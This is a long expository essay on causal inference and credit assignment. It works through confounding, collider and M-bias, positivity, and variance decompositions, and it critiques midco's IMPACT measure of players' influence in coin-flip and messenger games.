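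The adjusted figure is still useful as a limit. In *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder*, Peña (2020) studies this situation, in which the action, the common cause and the imperfect record each have two values and the record's errors are unrelated to the action and the outcome. He proves that the adjusted figure lies between the observed difference and the interventional one if the average outcome moves in the same direction with the record whether or not the person acted. In the example, results are higher in years that the newspaper called good, both with effort (7.84 against 6.15) and without it (1.85 against 0.16). An analyst who never learns what any year was really like can therefore correctly conclude that effort adds no more than 5.99, though it actually adds only 2.

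Peña also generated 10,000 sets of probabilities at random. The adjusted figure fell between the observed difference and the true effect in 94% of them, including most of those that failed his condition, but it was typically closer to the observed difference. He cautions that the probabilities in fields such as epidemiology aren't drawn at random, so the 94% may not apply to real data. The adjusted figure's tendency to stay near the observed difference is more important, because it shows that a rough adjustment can leave most of the bias in place.

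More data of the same kind would not help, but knowing how often the newspaper errs would. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, shows how to use the error rates to reconstruct the records that an accurate observer would have made. For a verdict that is right 80% of the time, the calculation is short. The number of truly good years with effort is

(0.8 × 370 − 0.2 × 130) / 0.6 = 450,

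where 370 and 130 are the numbers of years with effort that the newspaper called good and bad. The same sum recovers the results. The years with effort add up to a total result of 2,900 under the verdict "good" and 800 under "bad", and (0.8 × 2,900 − 0.2 × 800) / 0.6 = 3,600. Dividing 3,600 by 450 gives 8, the correct average for effort in good years. After three more calculations like this, back-door adjustment gives exactly 2, although we still can't tell which of the individual verdicts were wrong.

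Pearl warns that this repair makes the estimate more sensitive to chance variation in the sample, and that it gives a wrong answer if the assumed error rates are wrong. An analyst who believed that the newspaper was right 90% of the time would arrive at 5.28, hardly better than before. One who believed 75% could at least tell that something was wrong, because the calculation would put the average result of effort in bad years at −25, which is impossible. An analyst can estimate the error rates by checking a sample of years more carefully, or by using a second newspaper with independent errors. If the two newspapers were equally accurate, did better than guesswork and agreed 68% of the time, each would have to be right in 80% of years, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

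### Conditioning on a consequence of the action

Holding fixed everything in the records, and not only the kind of year, can distort the comparison as much as ignoring the year. Suppose effort improves the team's result only because the worker finishes more parts. Luck also affects the number of parts, so the worker finishes as many in some years without effort as in some years with it. If we compare years of the same kind in which the worker finished the same number of parts, the results are equal on average. Effort then appears to add nothing, because we have held fixed the number of parts, which is the only way effort improves the result.

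*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mistake can exaggerate or reverse an effect, not just shrink it towards zero as many researchers expect. This happens when an action influences the outcome through several routes with opposing effects. Suppose a worker's extra effort produces parts that add 3 to the team's result, but tiredness causes mistakes that subtract 1, for a total effect of 2. Holding the number of parts fixed gives −1, which makes effort look harmful. Holding the mistakes fixed gives 3, which exaggerates the benefit.

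Smit and colleagues' own illustration uses simulated data on education and breast cancer. In the simulation, more education raises the risk of breast cancer, but it also makes women less likely to smoke, which lowers the risk. The total effect is an increase of 2 percentage points. When they adjusted for smoking, the estimate rose to 13 points, though the size of the gap depends on the numbers they chose. Many researchers make such adjustments by habit. Smit and colleagues cite a review of studies that examined several risk factors at once, and about seven in ten of those studies adjusted every factor for all the others.

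In a group, one person's action often affects what the other members do. If the worker's effort inspires a colleague to try harder, the colleague's extra work is part of the worker's impact, but comparing only years in which the colleague did the same amount of work leaves it out. The pivotal probability also leaves out influence on other people because it holds their votes fixed, so the committee observer who persuades the members scores zero.

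Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. Smit and colleagues criticize it only in studies of the total effect. Someone who wants to know what effect a ballot has once everyone has decided can reasonably hold the other ballots fixed. Even then, the comparison may need further adjustment if an unrecorded factor affects both the other members' votes and the outcome.

### Conditioning on a common effect

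Conditioning can also produce an apparent impact where none exists. Suppose a and ω are independent fair coins and R = ω, so the action has no effect on the outcome and no correlation with it. If we discard every case in which both coins show tails, three equally likely cases remain.

| a | ω | R |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1 |
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 1 |

When a shows heads, R is 1 half the time. When a shows tails, R is always 1, because such a case stays in the records only if ω shows heads. The action therefore appears to lower the outcome by 1/2, but this difference comes entirely from the choice of cases, since neither coin has changed.

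Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider, because two arrows meet at it in a causal diagram. In this example, the collider is whether at least one coin shows heads. In *Endogenous Selection Bias*, Elwert and Winship (2014) treat conditioning on a collider as a central problem in drawing causal conclusions from data that is often hard to recognise. It can happen without deliberate adjustment. If a business magazine profiled only teams that had a hard-working star or a booming market, its readers would see the same false pattern, because every profiled team without a star would be in a booming market.

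*Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes a real case from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The available data came from people who had taken a test. Healthcare workers were tested often because of their exposure, and many other people were tested because they were seriously ill, so both groups were over-represented. A smaller share of the healthcare workers in the sample therefore had severe disease than of everyone else, which made it look as though working in a hospital protected people from it.

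In practice the error is often smaller than in the example with two coins. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that it can be as large as the bias from an ordinary common cause when the action and the outcome both directly affect the collider, and that it tends to be smaller when the connection is less direct. The paper also explains how to calculate an upper limit. Suppose the action affects who gets into the records, and some other factor affects both who gets in and the outcome. If this factor makes inclusion and the outcome each at most four times as likely, the selection can multiply a ratio of risks by at most about 5.2. If it makes each at most twice as likely, the limit is about 1.8. Even the smaller of these worst cases could make a harmless action look risky.

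A collider can also come before the action, so it isn't safe to adjust for everything that happened beforehand. Suppose the worker's private energy determines effort, the state of the market determines the result, and energy and the market are independent. Before the worker decides anything, the firm surveys morale, which is high if either the worker is energetic or the market is strong. If we compare only years with high morale, effort appears to reduce the chance of a good result, for the same reason as in the example with two coins. Analysts call this M-bias, after the shape of the diagram. Cinelli and colleagues use it to argue against the common advice to adjust for every earlier variable that predicts the action. Banack and colleagues cite work in which the bias was typically below 5%, though it could reach 10% to 25% in less favourable conditions. Analysts therefore have to weigh this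 risk against that of omitting a real common cause, which more than tripled the figure in the good-year example. If the analysis already adjusts for the survey, adjusting for the market as well removes the false association, because it blocks the same path at another point.

Adjusting for other variables affects the precision of the comparison without introducing bias. According to the guide by Cinelli and colleagues, adjusting for something that affects only the outcome, such as a machine breakdown unrelated to effort, removes some of the random variation and usually makes the estimate more precise. Adjusting for something that affects only the action, such as the worker's train being cancelled, can make the estimate less precise because it removes some of the variation in effort that the comparison needs. If an unmeasured common cause remains, this second kind of adjustment also enlarges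 the existing bias in linear models.

### What a player already knows

Game theorists similarly take a player's type as given when they calculate interim expected utility in a game of incomplete information. If the worker knows whether the year is good or bad, that is the worker's type. In a good year the worker compares 8 with 6, and in a bad year 2 with 0. Comparing 7.4 with 0.6 is useful to a rival firm that can see the worker's effort and wants to guess the state of the market, but the worker never chooses between those two values.

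This works even if the players don't know ω itself. If the worker sees only a forecast of a good year, and such forecasts are right 90% of the time, the worker expects 7.4 with effort and 5.4 without, which is again a difference of 2. In the standard version of these games, the players choose independently given their types, so any connection between one player's action and ω or the other players' actions runs through that player's own type. Conditioning on that type therefore blocks every back-door path.

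*How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?* (Brandenburger, 2007) explains the assumption behind conditioning on the shared variable. If two players see the same coin toss, their choices can always match, as if they were acting together, even though each chooses alone. The paper quotes Robert Aumann's example of two people who attended the same business school. A third person who doesn't know what the school teaches may expect them to behave alike without knowing what either will do, even if the two have never met.

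But shared signals can't explain every pattern of coordinated play. Brandenburger constructs a game in which each player also sees a private chance event, and proves that some patterns cannot arise from independent choices if the shared signals are unrelated to those events. Such a pattern could arise if the players talk after seeing their private events. Adjusting for a player's original type is then not enough, because the player's action also reflects what the other player saw, which may affect the outcome in some other way. We would have to include the conversation in what the player knows. A more basic difficulty for an outside analyst is that types are private by definition, and the records may contain only a rough indication of them.

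The same rule supports the objection TurnTrout raised under *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* that interim expected utility gives Ann no reason to shout "heads". TurnTrout also noted a resemblance to evidential decision theory, in which people treat their own choices as evidence about the world.

Although midco argued in his defence that the players have constant types, he otherwise conceded the point. "I played fast and loose with IEU [interim expected utility] in the intro section," he replied, adding that the later, formal part of the post explicitly makes the expected payoff depend on the type. The concession was reasonable because his introduction already assumes that each player's beliefs about the others make the best use of that player's information, and Ann's information includes the coin if she has seen it.

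Once she has seen the coin, both shouts are worth the same to her. She has to work out the value of the wrong shout from the rules of the game, because no player who has seen the coin ever makes that shout.

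## Actions fully determined by the shared variable

The records also contain no rounds in which Ann shouts the wrong side, however many rounds we collect. Back-door adjustment requires the average payoff over rounds where the coin lands heads and Ann shouts "tails", but there are no such rounds, so the average is zero divided by zero.

In *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, midco treats the lack of a comparison as decisive, because a player's expected payoff given the coin is then the same for every available action. This is true only because one action is available. Any player with a single option passes this test, even if that option decides the result.

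His conclusion that Ann has no impact is still right, for two separate reasons. The payoff doesn't depend on her shout. The coin also fully determines what she shouts, so her shout adds no variation of its own. To see which reason matters, we need a game in which only one of them holds.

### The obedient messenger

Suppose the referee flips the coin in one room and a cashier pays the players in another. The cashier never sees the coin, but a messenger always reports the result to her correctly. She pays everyone 1 if the message is "heads" and 0 if it is "tails".

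The messenger adds no variation, because the message always matches the coin. But if someone changed his message on the way, the payoff would change too, so he is pivotal in every round, whereas Ann never is. The two games still produce identical records. In half the rounds the coin lands heads, the word is "heads" and the payoff is 1, and in the other half the coin lands tails, the word is "tails" and the payoff is 0.

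Pearl's notation do(a) separates the two games. E(R | a) is the average outcome in the cases where a player happened to do a, and E(R | do(a)) is the average outcome if someone set the action to a from outside. In this notation, the interventional difference is

E(R | do(heads)) − E(R | do(tails)).

For the messenger, this is 1 − 0 = 1. For Ann, it is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, because the coin lands heads half the time whatever we make her shout. Without the "do", the difference is 1 in both games.

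If the cashier could see the coin, and followed the message with probability q and the coin otherwise, the interventional difference would be q and the records would be the same. The records are therefore compatible with every interventional difference from 0 to 1. When the payoff must lie between 0 and 1, they rule out only negative values, because the payoff is already at its maximum after a true "heads" and at its minimum after a true "tails".

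### Why more records don't help

Statisticians call the missing condition positivity. Each action must have a positive probability for every value of the conditioning variable that occurs. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) proves that when an action can affect an outcome, we cannot calculate the effect from records and a causal diagram without assuming some form of positivity. If a single recorded variable is the only common cause of the action and the outcome, positivity at each of its values is enough to calculate the effect.

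*Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes structural gaps from accidental ones. A gap is structural if people of a certain kind cannot take an action. *A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020) gives the example of a medical protocol that forbids a treatment above a certain age. A gap is accidental if some people of that kind do take the action but none of those who do happen to be in the sample. A larger sample can fill only an accidental gap.

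It can be hard to tell whether a gap is structural or accidental. In an example from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people in one group took the action. The gap is structural if such people always take the action, and accidental if 1% of them in the population don't. Zivich and colleagues call the researcher "unlucky" in the second case, but the chance of drawing 15 people who all took the action is then about 86%.

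Positivity also conflicts with the advice to condition on every common cause, because adding variables may make positivity harder to satisfy (*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, 2026). Suppose the messenger sometimes made mistakes and we recorded his hearing, his mood and the noise in the corridor. With enough detail we might predict each mistake, and again no two cases would differ only in the message.

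Sometimes we can narrow the question. If a worker made an effort in every good year but only in some bad ones, we could still measure what effort adds in bad years. Zivich and colleagues recommend restricting the population in this way, or asking about a policy that changes the action only where the records contain both choices. Neither approach helps with the obedient messenger, because he never sends different messages after the same coin result. We can learn only the average payoff when he behaves as usual from his records.

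### Rules, experiments and mistakes

If we know the cashier's instructions, we can calculate the interventional difference without any records, because the instructions give the payoff for all four combinations of coin and message, including the two that never happen. This depends on the cashier following her instructions in a situation she has never faced. If she would throw away a message that she somehow knew to be false, the instructions would give us the wrong payoff.

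An experiment avoids that assumption. We could flip a second coin and give the messenger a sealed card with its result. The average payoff would then be 1 with "heads" cards and 0 with "tails" cards. If we chose Ann's word by a second coin flip too, her team would win half the time with either word.

Occasional mistakes can serve as a natural experiment. Suppose the messenger misreports the coin with probability 0.1, independently of anything else that affects the payoff, and Ann mishears the referee equally often. On average, 1,000 rounds of each game would look as follows.

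| Coin | Word | Rounds | Payoff in Ann's game | Payoff in the messenger's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 450 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads | Tails | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | Tails | 450 | 0 | 0 |

Among rounds with the same coin result, changing Ann's word makes no difference, while changing the messenger's word makes a difference of 1. Back-door adjustment now gives the right answer in both games.

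Adjusting for the coin can still fail if the messenger's mistakes have a cause that also affects the payoff. Suppose a tenth of rounds fall on holidays, when the messenger always misreports and the cashier pays everyone regardless of the message. The messenger never misreports in other rounds. Adjusting for the coin then gives an interventional difference of 0.5, although the true difference is 0.9.

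Very rare mistakes are of limited use even when they are independent of everything else. With an error rate of one in a thousand, 1,000 rounds would contain one mistake on average, and the chance of seeing both kinds of mistake would be only about 15%. Zivich and colleagues give penicillin as a medical example. Doctors prescribe it to allergic patients only occasionally and by mistake, so the probability that an allergic patient receives it is positive but may be too small for a useful comparison.

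### The messenger's share of the variation

We can also split the variance of the payoff into a part from the coin and a part from the messenger's mistakes. With an error rate of 0.1, the players win half of all rounds, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. They win with probability 0.9 when the coin lands heads and 0.1 when it lands tails. These probabilities are 0.4 above and below the average of 0.5, so the coin accounts for 0.4² = 0.16 of the variance. The messenger's mistakes account for the remaining 0.09, which is the variance within each kind of round (0.9 × 0.1).

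| Error rate | Variance from the coin | Variance from the mistakes | Interventional difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.2401 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

As the messenger's mistakes become rarer, his share of the variance falls to zero, but the effect of changing the message stays the same. His share is largest when he ignores the coin and reports "heads" or "tails" at random. The share measures how far his messages depart from the coin's result, so a good messenger should have a low share.

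This split accounts for the coin first and then gives the messenger only the variation his message adds. Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, show that such a share has a causal interpretation if the variables accounted for earlier are suitable for back-door adjustment. The coin is suitable, so the 0.09 is variation that the messenger causes. The obedient messenger's zero share is also correct, but it means that he causes no variation beyond what the coin supplies, not that his message has no effect.

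Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, defend this way of assigning credit. In their example, train A's delay makes train B late, which delays train C. To find B's intrinsic contribution, they ask how late C would have been if B had inherited A's delay but added none of its own. A perfect copy of an earlier variable therefore contributes nothing. This result depends on including the earlier variable in the analysis. If we didn't know about the coin, we would credit the messenger with all the variance.

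Another measure of explained variance, from *The Explanatory Power of Causal Effects* (Stratton and Thor, 2026), is how much an outcome's variance would fall if we removed a variable's average causal effect. By this measure, the obedient messenger's message explains all of the variance and Ann's shout explains none. A variable scores zero if it has no effect or if it never varies. For example, if all workers had the same education, education would explain none of the variation in their wages, however much it raised them. The messenger's message varies from round to round, and stops varying only when we hold the coin fixed.

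Even on this measure, a small share doesn't imply a small effect. Stratton and Thor find that salt raises blood pressure by similar amounts in men and women, but it explains 7% of the variation among men and less than 1% among women. They note that someone who wants to raise incomes might care only about the effect of education, even if education explains little of the existing variation in income.

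### Forecasting, replacement and responsibility

The messenger's message is exactly as useful for forecasting as Ann's shout, because a forecaster who hasn't seen the coin doesn't need to know whether the payoff depends on the coin or on the word.

The messenger's own contribution to the variance is more useful when we are considering replacing him. If another obedient messenger took over, every result would stay the same. If an obedient messenger took over from one whose error rate was 0.1, a tenth of the results would change, though the average payoff would still be 1/2.

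Janzing and colleagues give the example of a driver who transports a bank's money. The driver could steal it and so has a large influence in the interventional sense, but an economist explaining the bank's revenue would reasonably count theft only if it happened with significant probability. But the bank's head of security should care about the interventional influence, because a thief might bribe a driver who has never stolen anything.

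Someone whose actions add no variation of their own may still be responsible for them. Suppose two messengers both have perfect records. One carries a sealed envelope he cannot open, so he has no real choice about the message. The other reads the result and reports it honestly when he could have lied, so his record reflects his character. Someone who carries out every harmful order also adds no variation to the orders, and few people would accept that as an excuse.

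In *Responsibility and blame*, the degree of blame also depends on what a person believed before acting. Someone who fires a live bullet while certain that the gun doesn't hold one can be fully responsible for the result but not to blame for it. A messenger who has no idea that the payoff depends on his message is in a similar position.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) also takes account of what it would have cost to act differently. Let δ be the amount by which another action would have reduced the probability of a bad outcome, and let c be how much more that action would have cost. The blameworthiness of the original action relative to the alternative is

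δ × (N − c)/N,

where c counts as zero if the alternative was cheaper, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value over all the alternatives.

Suppose the coin lands tails and the messenger knows it. A lie would have turned certain defeat into certain victory, so δ is 1. If lying would have cost him 60 and N is 100, his blameworthiness for the defeat is 0.4. This is an odd result for a man who told the truth, and it is acceptable only if the cost includes whatever is wrong with lying. Always telling the truth doesn't by itself make his blameworthiness zero, because the formula doesn't depend on how often he would have lied.

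### Choosing the alternative action

So far we have mostly compared a message with the opposite message, but we could also compare it with silence or with what the messenger usually says. The next table shows the actual payoff minus the expected payoff under each alternative when the messenger reports the coin correctly.

| Alternative | After a true "heads" | After a true "tails" |
|---|---|---|
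| The opposite message | 1 | −1 |
| Silence, if the cashier then pays nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Silence, if the cashier then looks at the coin | 0 | 0 |
| A message typical of him in all rounds, half of them "heads" | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A message typical of him after that coin result, if he never errs | 0 | 0 |

Researchers who train teams of AI agents on a shared reward face the same choice. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes one standard method, in which each agent receives the team's reward minus what the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action and the others had acted as they did. The default can be to do nothing. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead takes it from the agent's own experience, so that it approaches the action the agent performs most often.

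Other methods subtract from the outcome an average over everything the agent might have done in the same situation, weighting each action by its probability. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) describes COMA, a well-known example. For the messenger with an error rate of 0.1, when the coin lands heads, the credit is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for a true report and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for a false one. When it lands tails, the credit is −0.1 for a true report and 0.9 for a false one. The credits average zero, but their average square is 0.09, which is his share of the variance. Variance shares therefore already assume a particular alternative, which is the messenger's usual behaviour given the coin.

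The obedient messenger also shows that some reasonable demands on a measure of credit conflict. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists several desirable properties, including that actions with a causal effect receive some credit and that actions the agent would have taken anyway receive less. The messenger's report determines the payoff, but he was certain to make it anyway. A measure that reduces credit to zero for such actions can't also give him some credit for his effect on the payoff.

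The alternative can even change which of two causes is stronger. In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, Northcott (2008) invents data on plants grown from three breeds with three fertilizers, in which fertilizer accounts for 36 times as much of the variation in height as breed. The plants are initially divided equally among the breeds and among the fertilizers. Using only the tallest breed would raise the average height by 5 units. Giving the best fertilizer to 40% of the plants would raise the average by 3 units, and giving it to half of them would raise the average by 7.5. A farmer deciding whether to spend money on seed or fertilizer therefore needs to know which changes are possible.

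Some philosophers hope to avoid this choice by counting only alternatives that actually occur. *Causes that Make a Difference* (Waters, 2007) argues that a factor can be singled out as the cause if it varies in a population and accounts for the actual differences there. Factors that could have made a difference but did not vary are treated as background. In experiments on fruit flies, a particular gene varied and explained the differences in eye colour, while the proteins also needed for eye colour were the same in every fly.

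Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, replies that when we choose a population, we also choose which variations of the cause may count. The messenger's case supports him. Among rounds in which the coin lands heads, an obedient messenger's report never varies, so it is only a potential difference maker. If we add a few rounds with a dishonest messenger, the report becomes an actual difference maker, although the cashier follows the same rule.

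Research on harm needs a standard of comparison too. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes the default action part of the question and notes that this action need not be inaction. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of well-being and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about what that level is. A messenger who falsely reports "tails" harms the players if they are entitled to a payment, but he may only have failed to benefit them if nobody owes them anything.

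We also have to decide whether other people's actions stay fixed when we remove someone's contribution. Suppose a second messenger sets out whenever the first fails to arrive. If we remove the first messenger and hold the second one's actual behaviour fixed, no message reaches the cashier, so the first messenger seems essential. If we let the second messenger respond, the cashier receives the same message, so the first messenger's contribution is zero. The fixed comparison describes what his delivery did that day, while the flexible one is better for deciding whether to employ him.

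Holding other people's actions fixed can also make a person responsible for what others decide. Suppose a man moves a vase within a woman's reach and she then deliberately breaks it. If he had left it alone and she had made the same movement, she would have hit empty air, so the breakage counts as his doing. We could instead exclude other people's decisions, but then he could avoid responsibility by persuading her to break it for him.

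## Dividing the outcome's variance with the IMPACT measure

When we credit several people with shares of one result, the shares may add up to more than the whole. This happens with observed differences in the referee's game, where every shouter seems to account for the whole payoff although one coin determined it. midco designed IMPACT to avoid this double counting. Like COMA, it compares what a person did with what they usually do in the same situation, but it also applies to chance events, so a player and a coin can have shares of the same total.

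midco defines the measure on a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of arrows like Pearl's, without loops, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given the variables that point directly to it. We will call those variables its direct causes. Suppose we list the variables in causal order, so that each comes after its direct causes. In a Bayesian network, once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing else earlier in the list helps to predict it.

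The IMPACT of a variable v on the outcome R is

I(v) = E(R | v and its direct causes) − E(R | its direct causes).

IMPACT is the change in the expected outcome when someone who already knows the direct causes of v also learns the value of v. Each value of v has its own IMPACT, and these average to zero because the increases and decreases cancel, so midco uses their variance to describe how much v matters overall.

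In the counting-heads game, the coins have no direct causes, so we compare the expected payoff given Ann's coin with the overall average of n/2. Heads raises the expected payoff by 1/2 and tails lowers it by 1/2, which gives a variance of 1/4. In the referee's game, the coin ω also raises or lowers the expected payoff by 1/2, so the variance is again 1/4. ω is the direct cause of Ann's shout, and someone who knows ω already knows the payoff, so the shout's IMPACT is always 0. In the parity game, the chance of winning is 1/2 whatever Ann's coin shows, so the coin's IMPACT is also 0.

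| Game | Variance of each action's IMPACT | Variance of ω's IMPACT | Sum over all variables | Variance of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting heads, n players | 1/4 | (no ω) | n/4 | n/4 |
| Referee's coin | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Parity, two or more players | 0 | (no ω) | 0 | 1/4 |

R is also a variable in the network, but its IMPACT on itself is 0 in all three games because its direct causes determine it completely. If the payoff included its own random noise, R's share would be the variance of that noise.

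### Why the shares cannot exceed the total

The sums in the table never exceed the variance of R, and midco proves that this is true in every Bayesian network:

Σ Var(I(v)) ≤ Var(R).

He calls the result "IMPACT-scarcity". To see why it holds, we can imagine a forecaster who learns the variables one at a time in causal order and updates the expected value of R after each. The forecast starts at the overall average of R and ends at R, so the revisions add up to R minus its average.

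A revision must average zero, whatever the forecaster has learned so far. If the forecaster expected the next revision to be upward, they would already have raised the forecast. Later revisions are therefore uncorrelated with earlier ones. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add, so the variances of the revisions sum to Var(R).

The revision the forecaster makes on learning v may depend on everything learned earlier, but its average over all cases in which v and its direct causes have the same values is I(v). Over those cases, the forecast after learning v averages E(R | v and its direct causes). The forecast before learning v averages E(R | v's direct causes), because v is independent of everything else the forecaster has learned, given its direct causes. I(v) is the difference between these two averages.

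Averaging within groups of cases can reduce a variance but never increase it, so Var(I(v)) is at most the variance of the revision. Summing this inequality over all the variables gives the bound. midco's result is correct, but his proof as written omits the independence used in the previous paragraph, which is the only place where the arrows matter.

The proof also shows where the missing variance in the parity game is. The forecast stays at 1/2 until the forecaster sees the last coin, which moves the forecast up or down by 1/2, so this last revision accounts for all the variance of R. But these moves cancel when we average over the other coins, so the last coin's IMPACT is zero.

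Some variance is also left unassigned in less extreme cases. Suppose a good year adds 6 to a team's result, effort adds 3 in good years and 1 in bad ones, and a worker who can't tell which kind of year it is makes the effort half the time at random. The four equally likely results are 9, 6, 1 and 0, with a variance of 13.5. The year's share is 12.25 and the worker's is 1, which leaves 0.25 unassigned. This remainder exists because effort adds more in good years than in bad ones, an effect that neither the year nor the effort can account for alone. Dividing it requires a measure that considers variables in combination.

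The shares sum to the whole variance when each revision depends only on the variable itself and its direct causes. midco gives chain-shaped networks as an example. The game with the messenger is a chain, because the coin affects the message and the message affects the payoff. With an error rate of 0.1, the shares we calculated earlier, 0.16 for the coin and 0.09 for the messenger, sum to the whole variance of 0.25.

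### The size of a person's share

The variance in the original good-year example also divides completely between the year and the worker. In a good year the expected result is 7.8 and in a bad year 0.2, because the worker makes the effort in 90% of good years and 10% of bad ones. These values are 3.8 above and below the average of 4, so the year's share is 3.8² = 14.44. In a good year, making the effort raises the expected result from 7.8 to 8, and not making it lowers it to 6. The changes in a bad year are the same sizes with opposite signs. The worker's share is therefore 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 1.8² = 0.36. The two shares sum to 14.8, the variance of the result.

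Predicting the outcome from the worker's effort alone would have accounted for 11.56 of its variance of 14.8. IMPACT assigns most of that 11.56 to the year. The year's share also includes the effect of the effort that good years induce. If the worker had tried equally often in both kinds of year, that share would have been only 9.

For an action with two options, a short formula separates the two things that determine a person's share. Let p be the probability that the person chooses the first option, given the action's direct causes, and let D be the interventional difference between the options in those circumstances. Then

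Var(I(a)) = the average of p(1 − p)D² over the possible circumstances.

This works because an action's direct causes are always a suitable back-door adjustment set if the diagram is correct. For the worker, p(1 − p) is 0.09 and D is 2, which gives 0.36. For the obedient messenger, D is 1 but p(1 − p) is 0. For Ann, both factors are 0.

The bound limits how much of the existing variation different people can supply independently of one another. This scarcity does not mean that when one person has more ability to change the outcome, others must have less. Suppose five obedient messengers pass on the coin's result one after another. Changing any one of the five messages would change the payoff, so all five have an interventional difference of 1, but their shares are all zero. In the parity game, every player is pivotal in every round, however many players there are.

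### Which way the arrow points

In the usual diagram of the referee's game, arrows run from ω to each shout and from ω to the payoff. Suppose we reverse only the arrow between ω and Ann's shout. In the new diagram, Ann chooses her word as if by flipping a fair coin, ω takes the value she shouts, and the other players' shouts and the payoff depend on ω as before. Every combination of shouts, coin and payoff has the same probability as in the original game.

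Ann's shout now has no direct causes, so it raises or lowers the expected payoff by 1/2 and has a share of 1/4. Her shout is now the direct cause of ω and already reveals how the coin landed, so the share of ω falls to 0. The total is 1/4 in both diagrams, so the bound gives no reason to prefer either one.

The same thing happens when the action and the shared variable sometimes disagree. Suppose we draw the arrow in the good-year example from effort to the year, which would mean that one worker's effort could cause a boom. Effort then has a share of 11.56 and the year has 3.24, which also sum to 14.8. The table of 1,000 records fits both diagrams perfectly, so collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help us choose between them.

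midco's reply to TurnTrout that the causal order of ω and the action looks switched is therefore more than a side remark. The formula for IMPACT contains only ordinary conditional expectations, and agency enters through the choice of which variables count as the direct causes of which. If the arrows are causal, IMPACT describes what actions do. If we draw them to fit the probabilities and nothing else, it may only describe which variables we chose to list first. In the referee's game, we can settle the direction because the referee flips the coin before anyone shouts, and because making Ann shout the other word would not turn the coin over.

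Leaving arrows out causes a different error. Suppose an analyst who doesn't know about the referee draws a diagram of a hundred shouts with no arrows between them. Each shout then has an apparent share of 1/4, and the shares sum to 25, a hundred times the variance of the payoff. The bound doesn't apply because the diagram wrongly treats the shouts as independent. The analyst can at least tell from the impossible total that the diagram is wrong, whereas the reversed arrow gives a total that looks plausible.

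### Impact on a player's own payoff

midco also uses IMPACT to study how players affect their own payoffs. He represents a game of incomplete information as a network in which ω determines each player's type, the type is the direct cause of that player's action, and everything together determines the outcome. Types and outcomes have an IMPACT of zero because their direct causes determine them, so only ω and the actions can have any. If R is a player's own payoff, the IMPACT of the player's action is the interim expected utility of that action minus the payoff the player expects on average given the same type. midco calls this the action's "self-IMPACT".

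He claims that self-IMPACT is never positive, and is zero exactly when the action is a best response to what the others do. This can't be right in general. For each type, self-IMPACT averages zero over the actions the player takes, so if it is sometimes negative, it must sometimes be positive. In the counting-heads game, where Ann and everyone else receive the same payoff, showing heads has a self-IMPACT of +1/2.

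The claim does hold for deviations from a Nash equilibrium if we keep comparing with the equilibrium payoff. In equilibrium, all the actions that a player sometimes takes have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would drop the worse ones. These actions therefore have zero self-IMPACT, and any other action can at best equal their payoff. In counting heads, the only equilibrium is for everyone to show heads, which gives each player n. A player who showed tails instead would get n − 1, a difference of −1. midco seems to have kept this comparison when he moved on to players who make mistakes. But if Ann shows tails half the time, her average payoff falls, and showing heads becomes better than her average.

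If players with a common payoff are in equilibrium, every action they take has zero self-IMPACT. Since their payoffs are the same, every action also has zero IMPACT on the shared outcome, so each player's share is zero, however much they contribute. For example, if all the members of a team do their best every day, there is no variation in their effort for IMPACT to measure. The parity game with fair coins is also an equilibrium, because no player can do better by changing strategy while the others flip fairly. midco therefore has to study players who don't try to win if players with a common payoff are to get any credit under IMPACT.

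Players may not be in equilibrium even if every action they take has zero self-IMPACT. midco describes a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that always wins. If nobody uses it and everyone picks at random among the usual three moves, each of those moves does equally well on average and has zero self-IMPACT. But any player could win every round by switching to the fourth.

### A test for shared causes

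The impossible total of 25 for a hundred shouts suggests a way to check whether people's observed differences can all be separate contributions. Suppose the players choose independently, each has two equally likely actions, and R lies between 0 and 1. An action with observed difference D then moves the expected outcome up or down by D/2, so its share of the variance is D²/4. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. By the bound, then,

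Σ D² ≤ 1.

In Beth's committee of five independent voters, each observed difference is 3/8 and the squares sum to about 0.70. For Machover's five voters, each observed difference is 2/3 and the squares sum to 2.2, so their votes can't be independent. For a hundred shouters in the referee's game, the sum is 100.

Using correlations lets us drop the requirements that the actions are equally likely and that R lies between 0 and 1. An action's share of the variance, divided by the variance of R, equals its squared correlation with R. If the actions are independent, their squared correlations with any outcome therefore sum to at most 1. In the counting-heads game with a hundred players, the sum is exactly 1, because each player's action has a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome.

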